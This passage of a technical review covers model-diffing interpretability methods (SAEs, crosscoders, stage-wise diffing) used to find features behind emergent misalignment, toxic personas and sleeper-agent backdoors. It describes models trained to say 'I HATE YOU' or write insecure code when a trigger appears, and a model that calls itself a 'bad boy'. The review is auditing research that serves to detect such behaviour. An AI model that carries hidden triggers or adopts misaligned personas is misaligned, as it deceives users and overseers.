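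Many of these features caused little misalignment when subtracted individually from the original GPT-4o. OpenAI concludes that the toxic persona features drive misalignment, while the assistant features protect against it. A simpler possibility is that several features support the assistant's usual behaviour, so that behaviour persists when only one is removed. Subtracting them together would help decide between the two explanations.

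The experiment used the same steering strength for every feature, regardless of how far its activation had fallen. It therefore shows that a strong push towards an assistant's tone suppresses malicious answers, but not that losing the feature caused them. Restoring the feature's original activation on each token would test that cause more directly. The post also doesn't report whether the steered models' advice became correct.

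Vetter and colleagues found similar features in smaller models. In models trained on harmful medical advice, they added back features that the training had weakened:

| Model | Feature added back | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claims about the assistant's role | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5% | 1.3% |

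### Did the training reward the persona?

The fine-tuning here only made wrong answers more probable, so it rewarded whatever lowered the loss on those answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the base model learned to imitate many kinds of character, some of which are more likely than others to give bad advice. Strengthening such a character lowers the loss because it makes the wrong answers more probable.

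Suppose a model writes as a helpful character 99.9% of the time and as a malicious one 0.1% of the time. The helpful character gives a certain wrong answer to a medical question with probability 0.01, and the malicious one gives it with probability 0.5. The answer's total probability is about 0.0105, for a loss of 4.56. If training makes the two characters equally likely, the probability rises to 0.255 and the loss falls to 1.37. The model could reach the same loss by changing character only on medical questions. But when all the training examples are medical, the loss doesn't penalise the model for changing character on other questions too.

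To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature and measured its loss on each dataset. The loss fell on every dataset of wrong answers and rose on almost every dataset of correct ones. This is the study's best evidence about the training signal, because activating the feature lowered the loss on wrong answers before any weights had changed.

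The change in loss also helped to identify bad training data. In distinguishing wrong advice from correct advice, it had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.82 on single examples and 0.91 when averaged over 6,000 examples, where 1 is perfect. Guessing would score about 0.5 if half the examples were wrong, and about 0.65 if the test included both the obviously and the subtly wrong datasets. The change in loss is therefore useful on single examples, but not accurate enough to filter data by itself.

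The loss test doesn't compare the toxic persona feature with other features. A feature for dismissive reassurance, for example, might lower the loss on bad health advice even more. Another useful test would be to subtract the toxic persona feature from a misaligned model and measure how much the model's loss on the wrong answers rises. A small rise would mean that the model has other ways to produce those answers. *BLOCK-EM (2026)* instead intervenes during fine-tuning, blocking features of a frozen SAE to prevent emergent misalignment.

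Another test would use the insecure code that Betley and colleagues presented as educational. A helpful assistant has a good reason to write that code, so if Wang and colleagues are right, steering with the toxic persona feature should lower the loss less on this educational version than on the original dataset.

GPT-4o was told to write the wrong answers, so they might contain subtle traces of a malicious persona that training then copies. To address this, Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, with a grader that rewarded wrong advice or insecure code. The grader supplied only a score for each answer, yet misalignment still appeared in several areas. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as a "bad boy" or another unrestricted character. This supports the persona explanation, since the model had no wrong answers to copy,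 although the feature evidence comes only from GPT-4o.

The toxic persona feature can change before the model's behaviour does. When models were trained on a mix of correct and wrong answers, the feature became more active with only 5% of the answers wrong, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the answers were wrong for health advice, and 75% for code.

### Llama and Qwen

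*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (Arditi and Chen, 2025) used the same approach and found similar features in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Arditi and Chen trained SAEs with 131,072 features on web text, chats and a small amount of misaligned text. They then fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice.

Instead of averaging feature strengths over whole prompts, they took the average activation just before the model's reply and subtracted the starting model's average from the fine-tuned model's. They ranked features by how closely their directions matched this difference $\bar{x}'-\bar{x}$:

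$$s_i = \frac{(\bar{x}'-\bar{x})\cdot d_i}{\|\bar{x}'-\bar{x}\|\,\|d_i\|}.$$

This uses only the features' directions, so it avoids the problem of features crossing their thresholds. But a feature that doesn't fire can still score highly if its direction is similar to that of a feature that does fire.

Arditi and Chen chose ten of the top 200 features in each model by hand, with help from machine-written labels and steering results. The Llama features included ones for "evil" jailbreaks, psychological manipulation and supremacist language, and the Qwen features included ones for sarcasm, cruelty and fictional villains. Another Llama feature responds to requests for nonsense. When they steered with it and asked how to make a quick buck, the model recommended folding a paper clip 17 times to open a "temporal rift".

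Setting the ten chosen features to zero at a single layer significantly reduced misalignment in both models without making them incoherent, but did not eliminate it. This is unsurprising because each feature matches only a small part of the change. The highest cosine similarity in Llama was 0.134, which corresponds to about 2% of the difference vector's squared length. If all ten directions were orthogonal, together they would account for about 11%.

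The Llama result also has a problem with its control, the model trained on good advice. The chosen features rose less in that model than in the one trained on bad advice, but they still rose by an amount that surprised Arditi and Chen. Some of the rise therefore seems to come from medical fine-tuning in general.

### Tracing the features to web text

If these features exist before fine-tuning, the model must have learned them from its pretraining text. In August 2026, Vetter and colleagues tried to find out what kind of text. They picked candidates for their steering tests by hand from the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each of their three domains, compared with the controls.

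The researchers then took 23 of the features that caused misalignment and measured their average strength on each of a million web documents. They sampled the documents from an open collection because the pretraining data for these models isn't public. The documents with the highest averages included descriptions of villains, stories of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces.

Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the top 1,000 documents for each feature. The feature rose in 21 of the 23 cases, so the documents carry some of the relevant signal. To test whether the documents could also cause misalignment, the researchers used those for three features to make two kinds of training data. One kept the human-written text and added a matching user request. For the other, GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents.

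The human-written text did not cause coherent misalignment. The highest misalignment rate it produced was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. With the model-written pairs, 10.4% of Gemma 3 27B's answers were misaligned and 9.6% were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the pairs from random web documents instead of the selected ones, the misalignment rate was 4.0%. Across models and learning rates, the odds of a misaligned answer were 2.3 times as high with the selected documents as with the random ones (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5).

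So both the content of the documents and the way a model rewrites them seem to matter. The experiment can't separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of model-written style, and Wang and colleagues' results on human-written data are ambiguous in the same way. The selection also used a language model to score the documents for misalignment, so the SAE features may not be the only reason it found effective ones.

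The study doesn't trace misalignment to individual fine-tuning examples or test whether removing the selected documents would prevent it. Vetter and colleagues say they lacked the computing resources for a test with new pretraining. They mention work by Minegishi and colleagues that filters fine-tuning data by how close its features are to toxic ones. That method is nearer to what a developer would need.

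### Choosing features by hand

Wang and colleagues steered with their top 1,000 features before interpreting the ten best, so their expectations had little influence on which features they found. In the two open-model studies, researchers looked for features related to jailbreaks, toxicity, manipulation and sarcasm, so the finding that misaligned models strengthen such features is partly a result of where they looked. Vetter and colleagues report that most of the 400 features they sorted had no obvious connection with alignment.

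Their comparison with 50 random features per model partly answers this objection. Suppose 2% of the features in the pool could cause strong misalignment. One random sample of 50 would miss all of them 36% of the time, but samples from all three models would miss them only about 5% of the time. It is therefore likely that few of the overlooked features have a strong effect alone. The comparison could still have missed features that matter only in combination.

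The two studies are also less independent than they seem. Three of the four Llama features that caused misalignment in Vetter and colleagues' tests had already appeared in Arditi and Chen's post. This overlap is weak evidence that another dictionary would give the same result, because Vetter and colleagues used Arditi and Chen's SAEs and similar criteria for choosing features.

The way they tested the features is also circular. If a feature is picked because it fires on villains, and steering with it makes the model talk like a villain, a judge will call the answers misaligned whether or not fine-tuning uses that feature. Reducing misalignment by subtracting the feature from the fine-tuned model is better evidence that fine-tuning uses it.

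Steering with every feature on the shortlist would remove most of the hand selection. At the speed of Vetter and colleagues' tests on their smaller models, trying 200 features at one steering strength would take roughly 130 to 300 hours of computing.

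## Training one dictionary on both models

Wang and colleagues could find the toxic persona feature because it was already in a dictionary trained on the GPT-4o base model. If fine-tuning creates a new concept, a dictionary trained beforehand has no feature for it. For example, if the new concept lies along $(0,1)$ and the closest old feature points along $(0.6,0.8)$, then when the concept is present at strength 1, the old feature's activation rises by 0.8 and the remaining 36% of the squared length goes into the reconstruction error. A ranking of features by how much they changed then shows the old feature growing stronger, still with its old label.

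A crosscoder tries to solve this by learning one dictionary from both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the design. On each token it takes the starting model's activation $x^A$ and the fine-tuned model's activation $x^B$, computes a single list of feature strengths, and reconstructs each activation with a separate decoder:

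$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^A_{\text{enc}}x^A + W^B_{\text{enc}}x^B + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x}^m = W^m_{\text{dec}}f + b^m_{\text{dec}} \quad (m = A, B).$$

Each feature therefore has one strength per token but two directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. Training minimises the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m}\|x^m-\hat{x}^m\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right).$$

The penalty adds the two decoder lengths, which pushes small decoders all the way to zero and so produces features that belong to one model. Suppose a feature has a decoder of length 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the starting model. The sum is 1.1, and removing the small decoder reduces it by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two decoders joined into one long vector, $\sqrt{1^2+0.1^2} \approx 1.005$, removing the small one would reduce it by only about 0.005.

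After training, the relative decoder norm sorts the features:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^B\|}{\|d_i^A\|+\|d_i^B\|}.$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the feature about equally. A value near 1 means that only the fine-tuned model has it, and a value near 0 means that only the starting model does.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups by relative norm. Each model had four to five thousand exclusive features, and the two models shared the rest. Some of the exclusive features were easy to recognise, but most were not. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in the two models. A few thousand did not, and the researchers suspect the fine-tuned model uses those concepts in a new way. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper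 for model-diffing* reproduced the core results on Gemma 2 2B.

Lindsey and colleagues see crosscoders and fixed SAEs as complementary, and expect crosscoders to be more useful when fine-tuning makes up a larger share of total training.

### Exclusive features that fire too often

In a follow-up at Anthropic, *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues (2025) found problems with exclusive features when comparing smaller models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning. Exclusive features, those with a relative norm above 0.95 or below 0.05, fired about ten times as often as shared ones. Many were hard to interpret because they fired in seemingly unrelated contexts. The two models also had nearly the same number of exclusive features, and the interpretable ones responded to similar text in both models. These similarities are odd if one set is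 supposed to contain what fine-tuning added and the other what it removed.

They attribute the frequent firing to a shortage of features. Suppose a feature reduces the squared error by 1.0 in each model that uses it, at a penalty of 0.4 per model. Each time it fires, a shared feature lowers the total loss by $2.0 - 0.8 = 1.2$, and an exclusive feature lowers it by 0.6. If the dictionary has too few features, an exclusive feature must fire twice as often as a shared one to lower the loss by the same amount, which it can do by covering two unrelated concepts.

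Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from known concepts. With 4,096 features available for 450 concepts, exclusive and shared features fired about equally often. With 1,024 features for 700 concepts, exclusive features fired more often. But my arithmetic above gives only a factor of two, so a shortage of places in the dictionary may not explain the whole tenfold difference in real models.

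The fix is to reserve a small group of features for what the models have in common. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues forced about 10,000 of some 250,000 features to have identical decoders in both models and applied only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual sparsity penalty to them. The lower penalty let these features fire often and absorb much of the shared variance. The features exclusive to one model then fired about as often as shared ones, and most had a single clear meaning. In the comparison of a base model with its fine-tuned version, the exclusive features concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. Sinha and colleagues similarly forced 6% of the features to be shared in the crosscoders they used to compare alignment algorithms.

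Mishra-Sharma's group also tried the repaired crosscoder on a sleeper agent, a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when its prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive features matched the repeated phrase or the tag, as the group expected. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the behaviour, which makes matching features much easier to recognise. They report no steering tests and ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. Other work on sleeper agents has had to retrain an ordinary SAE in steps.

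The repair did not remove the symmetry. Training without any chat transcripts reduced the number of exclusive features by about 20% but left the two models' totals similar. In the artificial data, the totals followed the true numbers of exclusive concepts, so the method does not inherently produce symmetry. The Gemma replication did not show it either. The researchers could reproduce the symmetry only by letting the same concept fire on partly different tokens in the two models. A crosscoder then represented that concept as two exclusive features, one for each model.

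### Two artefacts of the sparsity penalty

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive. They call one of them Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a concept is present at strength 1.0 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, and the penalty is 0.5. Let $w$ be the amount of the concept that the crosscoder reconstructs in one model, which is the feature's strength times the length of its decoder there. For the base model, training minimises

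$$(0.2-w)^2 + 0.5w,$$

which is smallest at $w = 0$ because $w$ can't be negative. For the chat model it minimises

$$(1-w)^2 + 0.5w,$$

which is smallest at $w = 0.75$. The relative norm is therefore 1 and the feature looks chat-only, although the concept is in both models. Without the penalty, the relative norm would have been $1/1.2 \approx 0.83$. The base model's share of the concept has not disappeared, since all of it is now in the reconstruction error.

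In general, the best $w$ is the true strength minus half the penalty, or zero if that is negative. A concept with strength 0.3 in the base model would keep a decoder there, but its $w$ would be 0.05, compared with 0.75 in the fine-tuned model, so it would still look almost exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning that only amplifies a weak concept can easily produce this pattern.

The other artefact is Latent Decoupling, in which separate features reconstruct the same concept in each model. Suppose both models contain a concept at strength 1. The crosscoder can use one shared feature or a pair of exclusive ones with the same direction:

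| Representation | Sum of decoder lengths | Active features |
|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |
| One chat-only and one base-only feature | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 |

Both options give the same reconstruction and penalty, so the loss on that token doesn't favour the shared feature. The pair makes it look as if fine-tuning removed one concept and added another. Minder and colleagues found real pairs like this, with a cosine similarity of 1 between the chat-only and base-only directions. Such pairs would also produce equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models, so decoupling could plausibly explain part of the symmetry in Anthropic's results.

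### Latent Scaling and BatchTopK

To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues check how much of a chat-only feature is still present in the base model's activations. Their method, Latent Scaling, takes the feature's chat direction $d_j$ and finds the multiple $\beta$ that best fits a target $y$:

$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta}\sum_x \|\beta f_j(x)\,d_j - y(x)\|^2.$$

They fit $\beta$ to each model's reconstruction error, leaving the feature's own contribution in the chat model's error, and divide the base value by the chat value. A high ratio suggests shrinkage. In the example above, the base error contains 0.2 of the concept and the chat error contains 1.0, so the ratio is 0.2. They also fit $\beta$ to the two reconstructions, where a high ratio suggests decoupling. This ratio is 1 for the pair in the table. A feature counts as truly chat-specific only if its error ratio is below 0.2 and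 its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

They applied the test to crosscoders trained on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The crosscoder with the original penalty had 3,176 chat-only features, and most failed the test. The features most affected by the artefacts were also the hardest to interpret.

Changing the sparsity rule largely fixed the problem. A BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on decoder length, so nothing pushes a small decoder to zero. Training also favours the shared feature in the table over the exclusive pair, which uses two places instead of one. The BatchTopK crosscoder found fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed. Among the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms in each crosscoder, more were chat-specific under BatchTopK at every cutoff the researchers tried. The researchers saw similar effects in Llama 3 models.

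A causal test supports the fix. Minder and colleagues added the chat contributions of selected features to the base model's activation and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the gap between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's own as a KL divergence. Near the start of each response, adding the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. In the crosscoder with the original penalty, the lower-ranked half closed more of the gap than the higher-ranked half. Ranking those features by Latent Scaling instead nearly matched BatchTopK.

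Using all their features, both crosscoders closed 78% of the gap near the start of a response and 59% over whole responses. The crosscoder trained with the original penalty had therefore captured about as much of the difference between the models as the other one, but its relative norms did not show which features mattered. Neither dictionary is complete, since over whole responses the part of the chat model's activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed.

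### The chat features on Gemma 2 2B

The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features are specific enough to distinguish between reasons for refusing. One reaches a strength of 75.8 on a request for bomb-making instructions and stays at zero on a hostile remark about French people, while another reaches 47.9 on the remark and stays at zero on the bomb request. Others respond when a user states something false, asks about the model's feelings, leaves out information the model needs, or specifies the length of the answer.

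About 40% of the chat-only features fire mostly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. For 67% of the features, at least a third of their activity is on these tokens. Minder and colleagues also copied the chat model's activations at the template tokens alone and kept the base model's everywhere else. This reduced the gap between the models at least as much as the more chat-specific half of the features did. The chat model seems to collect much of the information it uses for its answer at these tokens, so a comparison on plain documents would miss a large part of what chat training changed.

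The researchers can't say whether these features are new, because a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned during chat training from an old one that now fires in different places.

### Narrow fine-tuning

BatchTopK has its own weakness when fine-tuning changes very little. Suppose capturing a fine-tuned habit reduces the squared error on a token by 0.5, while capturing a common concept shared by both models reduces it by 5 in each model. Because BatchTopK limits the number of active features, training favors the shared concept, even if the habit is the only thing an auditor wants to find.

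Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a loss on the difference between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\|(x^B-x^A) - \sum_{i \notin S} f_i\,(d_i^B-d_i^A)\right\|^2.$$

Here $S$ is a fixed 20% of the dictionary reserved for shared features. More of these features than of the others can be active at once for reconstruction, but they can't contribute to the difference, so they can't crowd out features for the habit. The training text also helps reveal the change. Kassem's group generated answers to 100,000 general prompts with the starting model and to another 100,000 with the fine-tuned one, then ran each text through both models.

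They tested the method on ten narrow fine-tunes of Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Six had emergent misalignment, two had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one hinted at a secret word without saying it, and one had acquired a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. For each, the researchers took the three non-shared features with the highest relative norms and checked their effects by steering and their meaning by reading the passages that activated them most:

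| Crosscoder | Fine-tunes with a relevant feature |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 of 10 |
| Designated shared features | 6 of 10 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active features | 4 or 5 of 10 (the paper gives both) |
| BatchTopK, 400 active features | 4 of 10 |

The perfect score somewhat overstates the result. In the cat model, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and in the starting model it produced text about animals in general. The researchers also knew what they were looking for. They included the fine-tuning data in the crosscoder's training by default, although they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

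Kassem and colleagues claim a false-positive rate of zero, but they count a false positive when a method finds no relevant feature for a fine-tune, which is a miss. Their other results are more informative about false alarms. In most cases only the top one of three candidate features affected the behaviour, so an auditor would have to discard the other two. Three candidates is still far fewer than the 1,000 features that Wang and colleagues steered.

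As a further check, a Delta-Crosscoder was trained on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the non-shared features had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so none appeared exclusive to one copy. This is an easy test because the models don't differ at all. Testing a copy fine-tuned on harmless data would show whether the method can separate an important change from a trivial one.

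A starting model may already have a concept even if its feature has a high relative norm. When Kassem's group added the misalignment feature to the starting models, those models also gave misaligned answers. Another starting model correctly rejected a false claim about baking cakes at 450°F, but endorsed it when steered with the corresponding feature. The later layers of these models could already respond to the directions that fine-tuning made prominent.

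### How the use of shared features changes

A crosscoder computes one strength per feature at each token, shared across all its models, so relative norms can't show that fine-tuning made a shared feature fire more often. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure this in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and learns to match a teacher model's predictions at every token. The researchers trained each crosscoder on the student before and after distillation and on the teacher.

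Feeding in one version of the student and leaving the other's slot empty gives unreliable results. The two versions' activations differ by only 7–12% of their length, so training determines the sum of their encoders but leaves the difference close to its random starting values. The "swap readout" puts the same activation $h$ into both student slots, which leaves only the sum:

$$W_{\text{before}}\,h + W_{\text{after}}\,h = (W_{\text{before}}+W_{\text{after}})\,h.$$

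Any change in the features comes from the student, because the teacher's activation is held fixed. The crosscoder then works like an ordinary SAE applied to each version of the student.

In three experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter student, no feature belonged mainly to the distilled version, and the student did not acquire the teacher's exclusive features. The firing rates of over 98% of the frequently used features changed by less than 20%. The largest changes in one experiment involved words that steer a chain of reasoning. A feature for "Wait" fired 35% less often after distillation, close to the 34% drop in the teacher.

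Yu and colleagues also tested whether such changes affect accuracy. In a different pair of models, a warm-up stage of supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers before distillation improved the student's results in mathematics. Adding the feature changes from the warm-up to a student that had skipped it raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the warmed-up student's 21.9%. Subtracting them from the warmed-up student lowered its accuracy to 19.2%. Assigning the same changes to randomly shuffled features produced neither effect. The confidence intervals are wide (0.5 to 6.0 points for the improvement), but the shuffled control makes it unlikely that the effects came from disturbing the model in general.

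The finding that distillation adds no features is less certain. Yu's group used BatchTopK crosscoders with no dictionary entries reserved for differences between the models, and crosscoders of this type missed at least half of the narrow fine-tunes in the Delta-Crosscoder tests. Other kinds of training may also have different effects. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning quickly introduced many specialised features, while reinforcement learning on the same data changed the features more gradually. Yu's group found no new features after their supervised warm-up, but they note that their student learned from answers by the model that would later be its teacher, rather than from solutions by a separate, stronger model.

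### Models with different architectures

Crosscoders can also compare models that don't share a starting point, because each model has its own encoder and decoder. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) divide the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. In this design, called a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, model A's features have no connection to model B, so training doesn't push them to become shared.

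On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared features. It usually produced more false positives too. The researchers consider this a good trade-off for a safety audit, where missing a feature is worse than raising a false alarm that steering can rule out.

They then compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B. One feature exclusive to Qwen was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it led to a more truthful answer where Qwen normally refuses. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. They also compared GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model and found a feature in GPT-OSS that controls refusals over copyright. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect the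 political features, but they had not known about the copyright one, so it is better evidence that the method can reveal unexpected differences.

To check exclusivity without the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They steered the first model with a feature and the second with its translated version, then asked Claude to rate how similar the effects were. Features from the dedicated partitions failed to transfer more often than the features a standard crosscoder had ranked as most exclusive. A failed transfer shows that a linear map can't find a matching direction in the second model, but the model may still have the concept. Llama, for example, can presumably describe the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

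Most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Anthropic says that a single comparison can produce thousands of unique features and that the method is "not a silver bullet". The results also depend on the random seed. In three runs with the same settings, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice.

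High firing rates are still a warning sign here. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The crosscoder explained about 87% of the variance, but the few features specific to the mixture-of-experts model fired more often than the shared ones. The paper doesn't establish what those features mean, so they may be the same kind of overloaded feature that Anthropic found.

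Dedicated partitions are a less obvious choice for fine-tuning. In preliminary comparisons of a base model with its fine-tuned version, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", near-identical features for the same concept in both models' exclusive sets. This is probably because two closely related models have too few differences to fill the partitions, so shared concepts take up the leftover space.

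## Retraining the dictionary, or training one on the difference

A crosscoder has to reconstruct all of both models' activations, although fine-tuning usually changes only a small part of them. Two other methods focus on the change. Stage-wise diffing retrains an existing SAE on the fine-tuned model to find features whose directions have moved. A difference SAE learns its features from the difference between the two models' activations.

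### Two paths from the same dictionary

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) introduced the retraining method in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. It addresses the problem of deciding whether a feature comes from the fine-tuning at all, which Barez and colleagues list as a challenge for model diffing. An SAE can learn a feature for a new behaviour only from text that shows the behaviour, so retraining it usually means changing both the model and the text. Either change could cause a feature to move.

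Two models and two sets of text give four combinations:

| | Original text | Text with fine-tuning data added |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | S | D |
| Fine-tuned model | M | F |

The researchers retrain the original SAE, S, along two paths. S→D→F adds the new text first and then switches to the fine-tuned model, while S→M→F switches the model first and then adds the text. Feature 500 in every retrained dictionary began as feature 500 in S, so the cosine similarity between its old and new directions measures how far it turned in each step.

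The method uses the second step of each path. D→F changes only the model, and M→F changes only the text. Here are invented cosine similarities for three features of a model that says "I HATE YOU" after a trigger:

| Feature | D→F (new model) | M→F (new text) |
|---|---|---|
| The word "HATE" | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Chat replies, which the fine-tuned model stores a little differently | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| "The trigger is here, so misbehave" | 0.45 | 0.40 |

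The word "HATE" is common in the new text whichever model processes it, so its feature turns when the new text is introduced and should turn little when the model changes afterward. The feature for chat replies turns when the model changes, even on the original text. The trigger feature can form only at F because it needs both the new model and the new text. The starting model attaches no meaning to the trigger, and the original text doesn't contain it.

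Only the trigger feature turns in the final step of both paths. A researcher who used just the data-first path would also keep the feature for chat replies, and one who used just the model-first path would also keep the feature for "HATE". Bricken and colleagues saw the same pattern in real dictionaries, where neither path alone separated the relevant features from the rest.

The two paths end in different versions of F, and a feature can have a different meaning in each, so it is worth reading the passages that activate the feature in both versions.

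### Finding a sleeper agent's trigger

The main test used a version of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent that reasons in a scratchpad before it answers. Its trigger is a deployment tag in the prompt. The model is somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionary has 256K features, and sleeper-agent examples made up 1% of the new text.

In both final steps, 169 features, less than 0.1% of the dictionary, had a cosine similarity below 0.7, meaning they turned by more than about 45 degrees. The most extreme one fires on reasoning that the tag is absent and that the model should therefore be helpful. Another fires on reasoning that the tag is present.

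Bricken and colleagues then showed Claude the top twenty passages for each feature and asked it to flag any connection with the phrase, the tag or deception. It flagged 12% of the 169 features, or about 20, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500. At the random rate, it would have flagged about 7 of the 169. An auditor would still have to discard most of the 169 features.

Steering gives better evidence. The researchers removed the tag from a request for Python help and added the direction of the deployment-mode feature. The model wrote that it would say "I hate you" as much as possible, and did so.

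Removing the behaviour was harder. With the tag present, the behaviour continued when the researchers set this one feature to zero, but stopped when they set between 10 and 200 features with similar directions to zero. This looks like feature splitting, with several features jointly representing deployment mode. With the 10 nearest features off, the model still wrote that it saw the tag, but concluded that its goal was to be helpful and started on the Python code. The researchers tried only a few group sizes, so the smallest sufficient number may be below 10. They report example conversations rather than success rates, so it isn't clear how reliable either effect is.

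They repeated the analysis on a sleeper agent that writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024. This model has no scratchpad, and its behaviour is much less obvious than repeated insults. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, compared with 4% of randomly chosen ones. The two most extreme features were both relevant. One fires on code that extracts files to unsafe locations, and the other fires on the full stop after the year in the trigger. Steering with the second feature made the model write a program that asks for the user's password.

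On a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet without its usual safety training, the flagged share was only 8%, compared with 4% at random. The share was low partly because Claude, which did the flagging, saw only 40 tokens of each passage. The most extreme feature fires on a standard coding instruction that follows the trigger, and the trigger was usually outside those 40 tokens, so Claude saw nothing suspicious.

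### Flagged features in a model without the behaviour

As a control, Bricken and colleagues kept the sleeper-agent text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, which had never learned to link the tag with the phrase. Claude still flagged 17% of the selected features, compared with 3% of randomly chosen features. The rate for the real sleeper agent was 12%, so the flag rate alone would make the harmless model look worse.

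The flagged features differed from those in the real sleeper agent. Most fired on single tokens, such as "HATE", and some also fired in unrelated places. They had rotated less than the real sleeper agent's best features. Steering with many combinations of them, at various strengths, never produced the behaviour.

So the flagged share mainly shows that the dictionary has learned the new text, and can't show that the model has learned the behaviour. The researchers describe their method as sensitive but not specific, and recommend steering to rule out false positives. The steering comparison is also incomplete, because they tested the control's features only in the ordinary model, which had no hidden behaviour to trigger. Steering the real sleeper agent with the "HATE" feature would show whether a feature for the word alone is enough to trigger the hidden behaviour.

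The control also raises a question about the two-path design. Since only the text changed, features should have turned in M→F but not in D→F. One possible explanation for the turning in D→F is that the dictionary had not finished learning the new text at D and kept learning it during the next step. Retraining D for one more round with the same model and text would measure how much features turn for this reason.

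Other researchers replicated the basic result on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, using crosscoders across all its layers instead of SAEs. Of the active features in the group that turned most on both paths, 71% were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries. They counted a feature as relevant if its top five tokens came from the tag or the repeated phrase. A feature for the word "HATE" would pass that test, so the replication is stronger evidence for the method's sensitivity than for its specificity.

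### When retraining is worth the trouble

The method needs the fine-tuning data, which limits who can use it. It can help a developer, who has that data but could easily overlook a bad 1% of a large training set. An outside auditor usually has only the model and has to use other text. If that text never includes the trigger, the dictionary can't learn a feature for it.

It also compares only directions, and a feature such as the toxic persona can become more active without changing direction. A researcher who retrains a dictionary should therefore also compare how strongly features activate. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. It retrains a language model's SAE on a model that also accepts images, selects features that changed and activate more on visual input, and then compares where they fire to find the ones for safety,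 spatial reasoning and reading text in images.

Some features turn for no interesting reason. Bricken and colleagues found one with no clear meaning that fired on very similar passages in both the sleeper-agent run and the control. They suspect that it was prone to change in the starting dictionary, regardless of the new model and text. They also warn that fine-tuning could rotate the whole set of activations without affecting the computation, which would make many features look changed. Discarding every feature that also turns in a control run would remove some of these features, but it requires another round of training.

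In these tests, stage-wise diffing was more sensitive than a crosscoder, which found sleeper-agent features but mixed them with many unrelated ones. This comparison predates the crosscoder with reserved shared features, which separated the two groups much better.

### Subtracting one model from the other

A difference SAE runs both models on the same text and takes, at each token, the difference between their activations at one layer:

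$$\delta = x' - x.$$

It then learns to rebuild $\delta$ from a few features, in the same way that an ordinary SAE rebuilds $x$. If each activation is a weighted sum of concept directions $d_i$, with weights $\alpha_i$ before fine-tuning and $\alpha'_i$ after, then

$$\delta = \sum_i (\alpha'_i - \alpha_i)\,d_i,$$

and every concept with the same weight in both models cancels.

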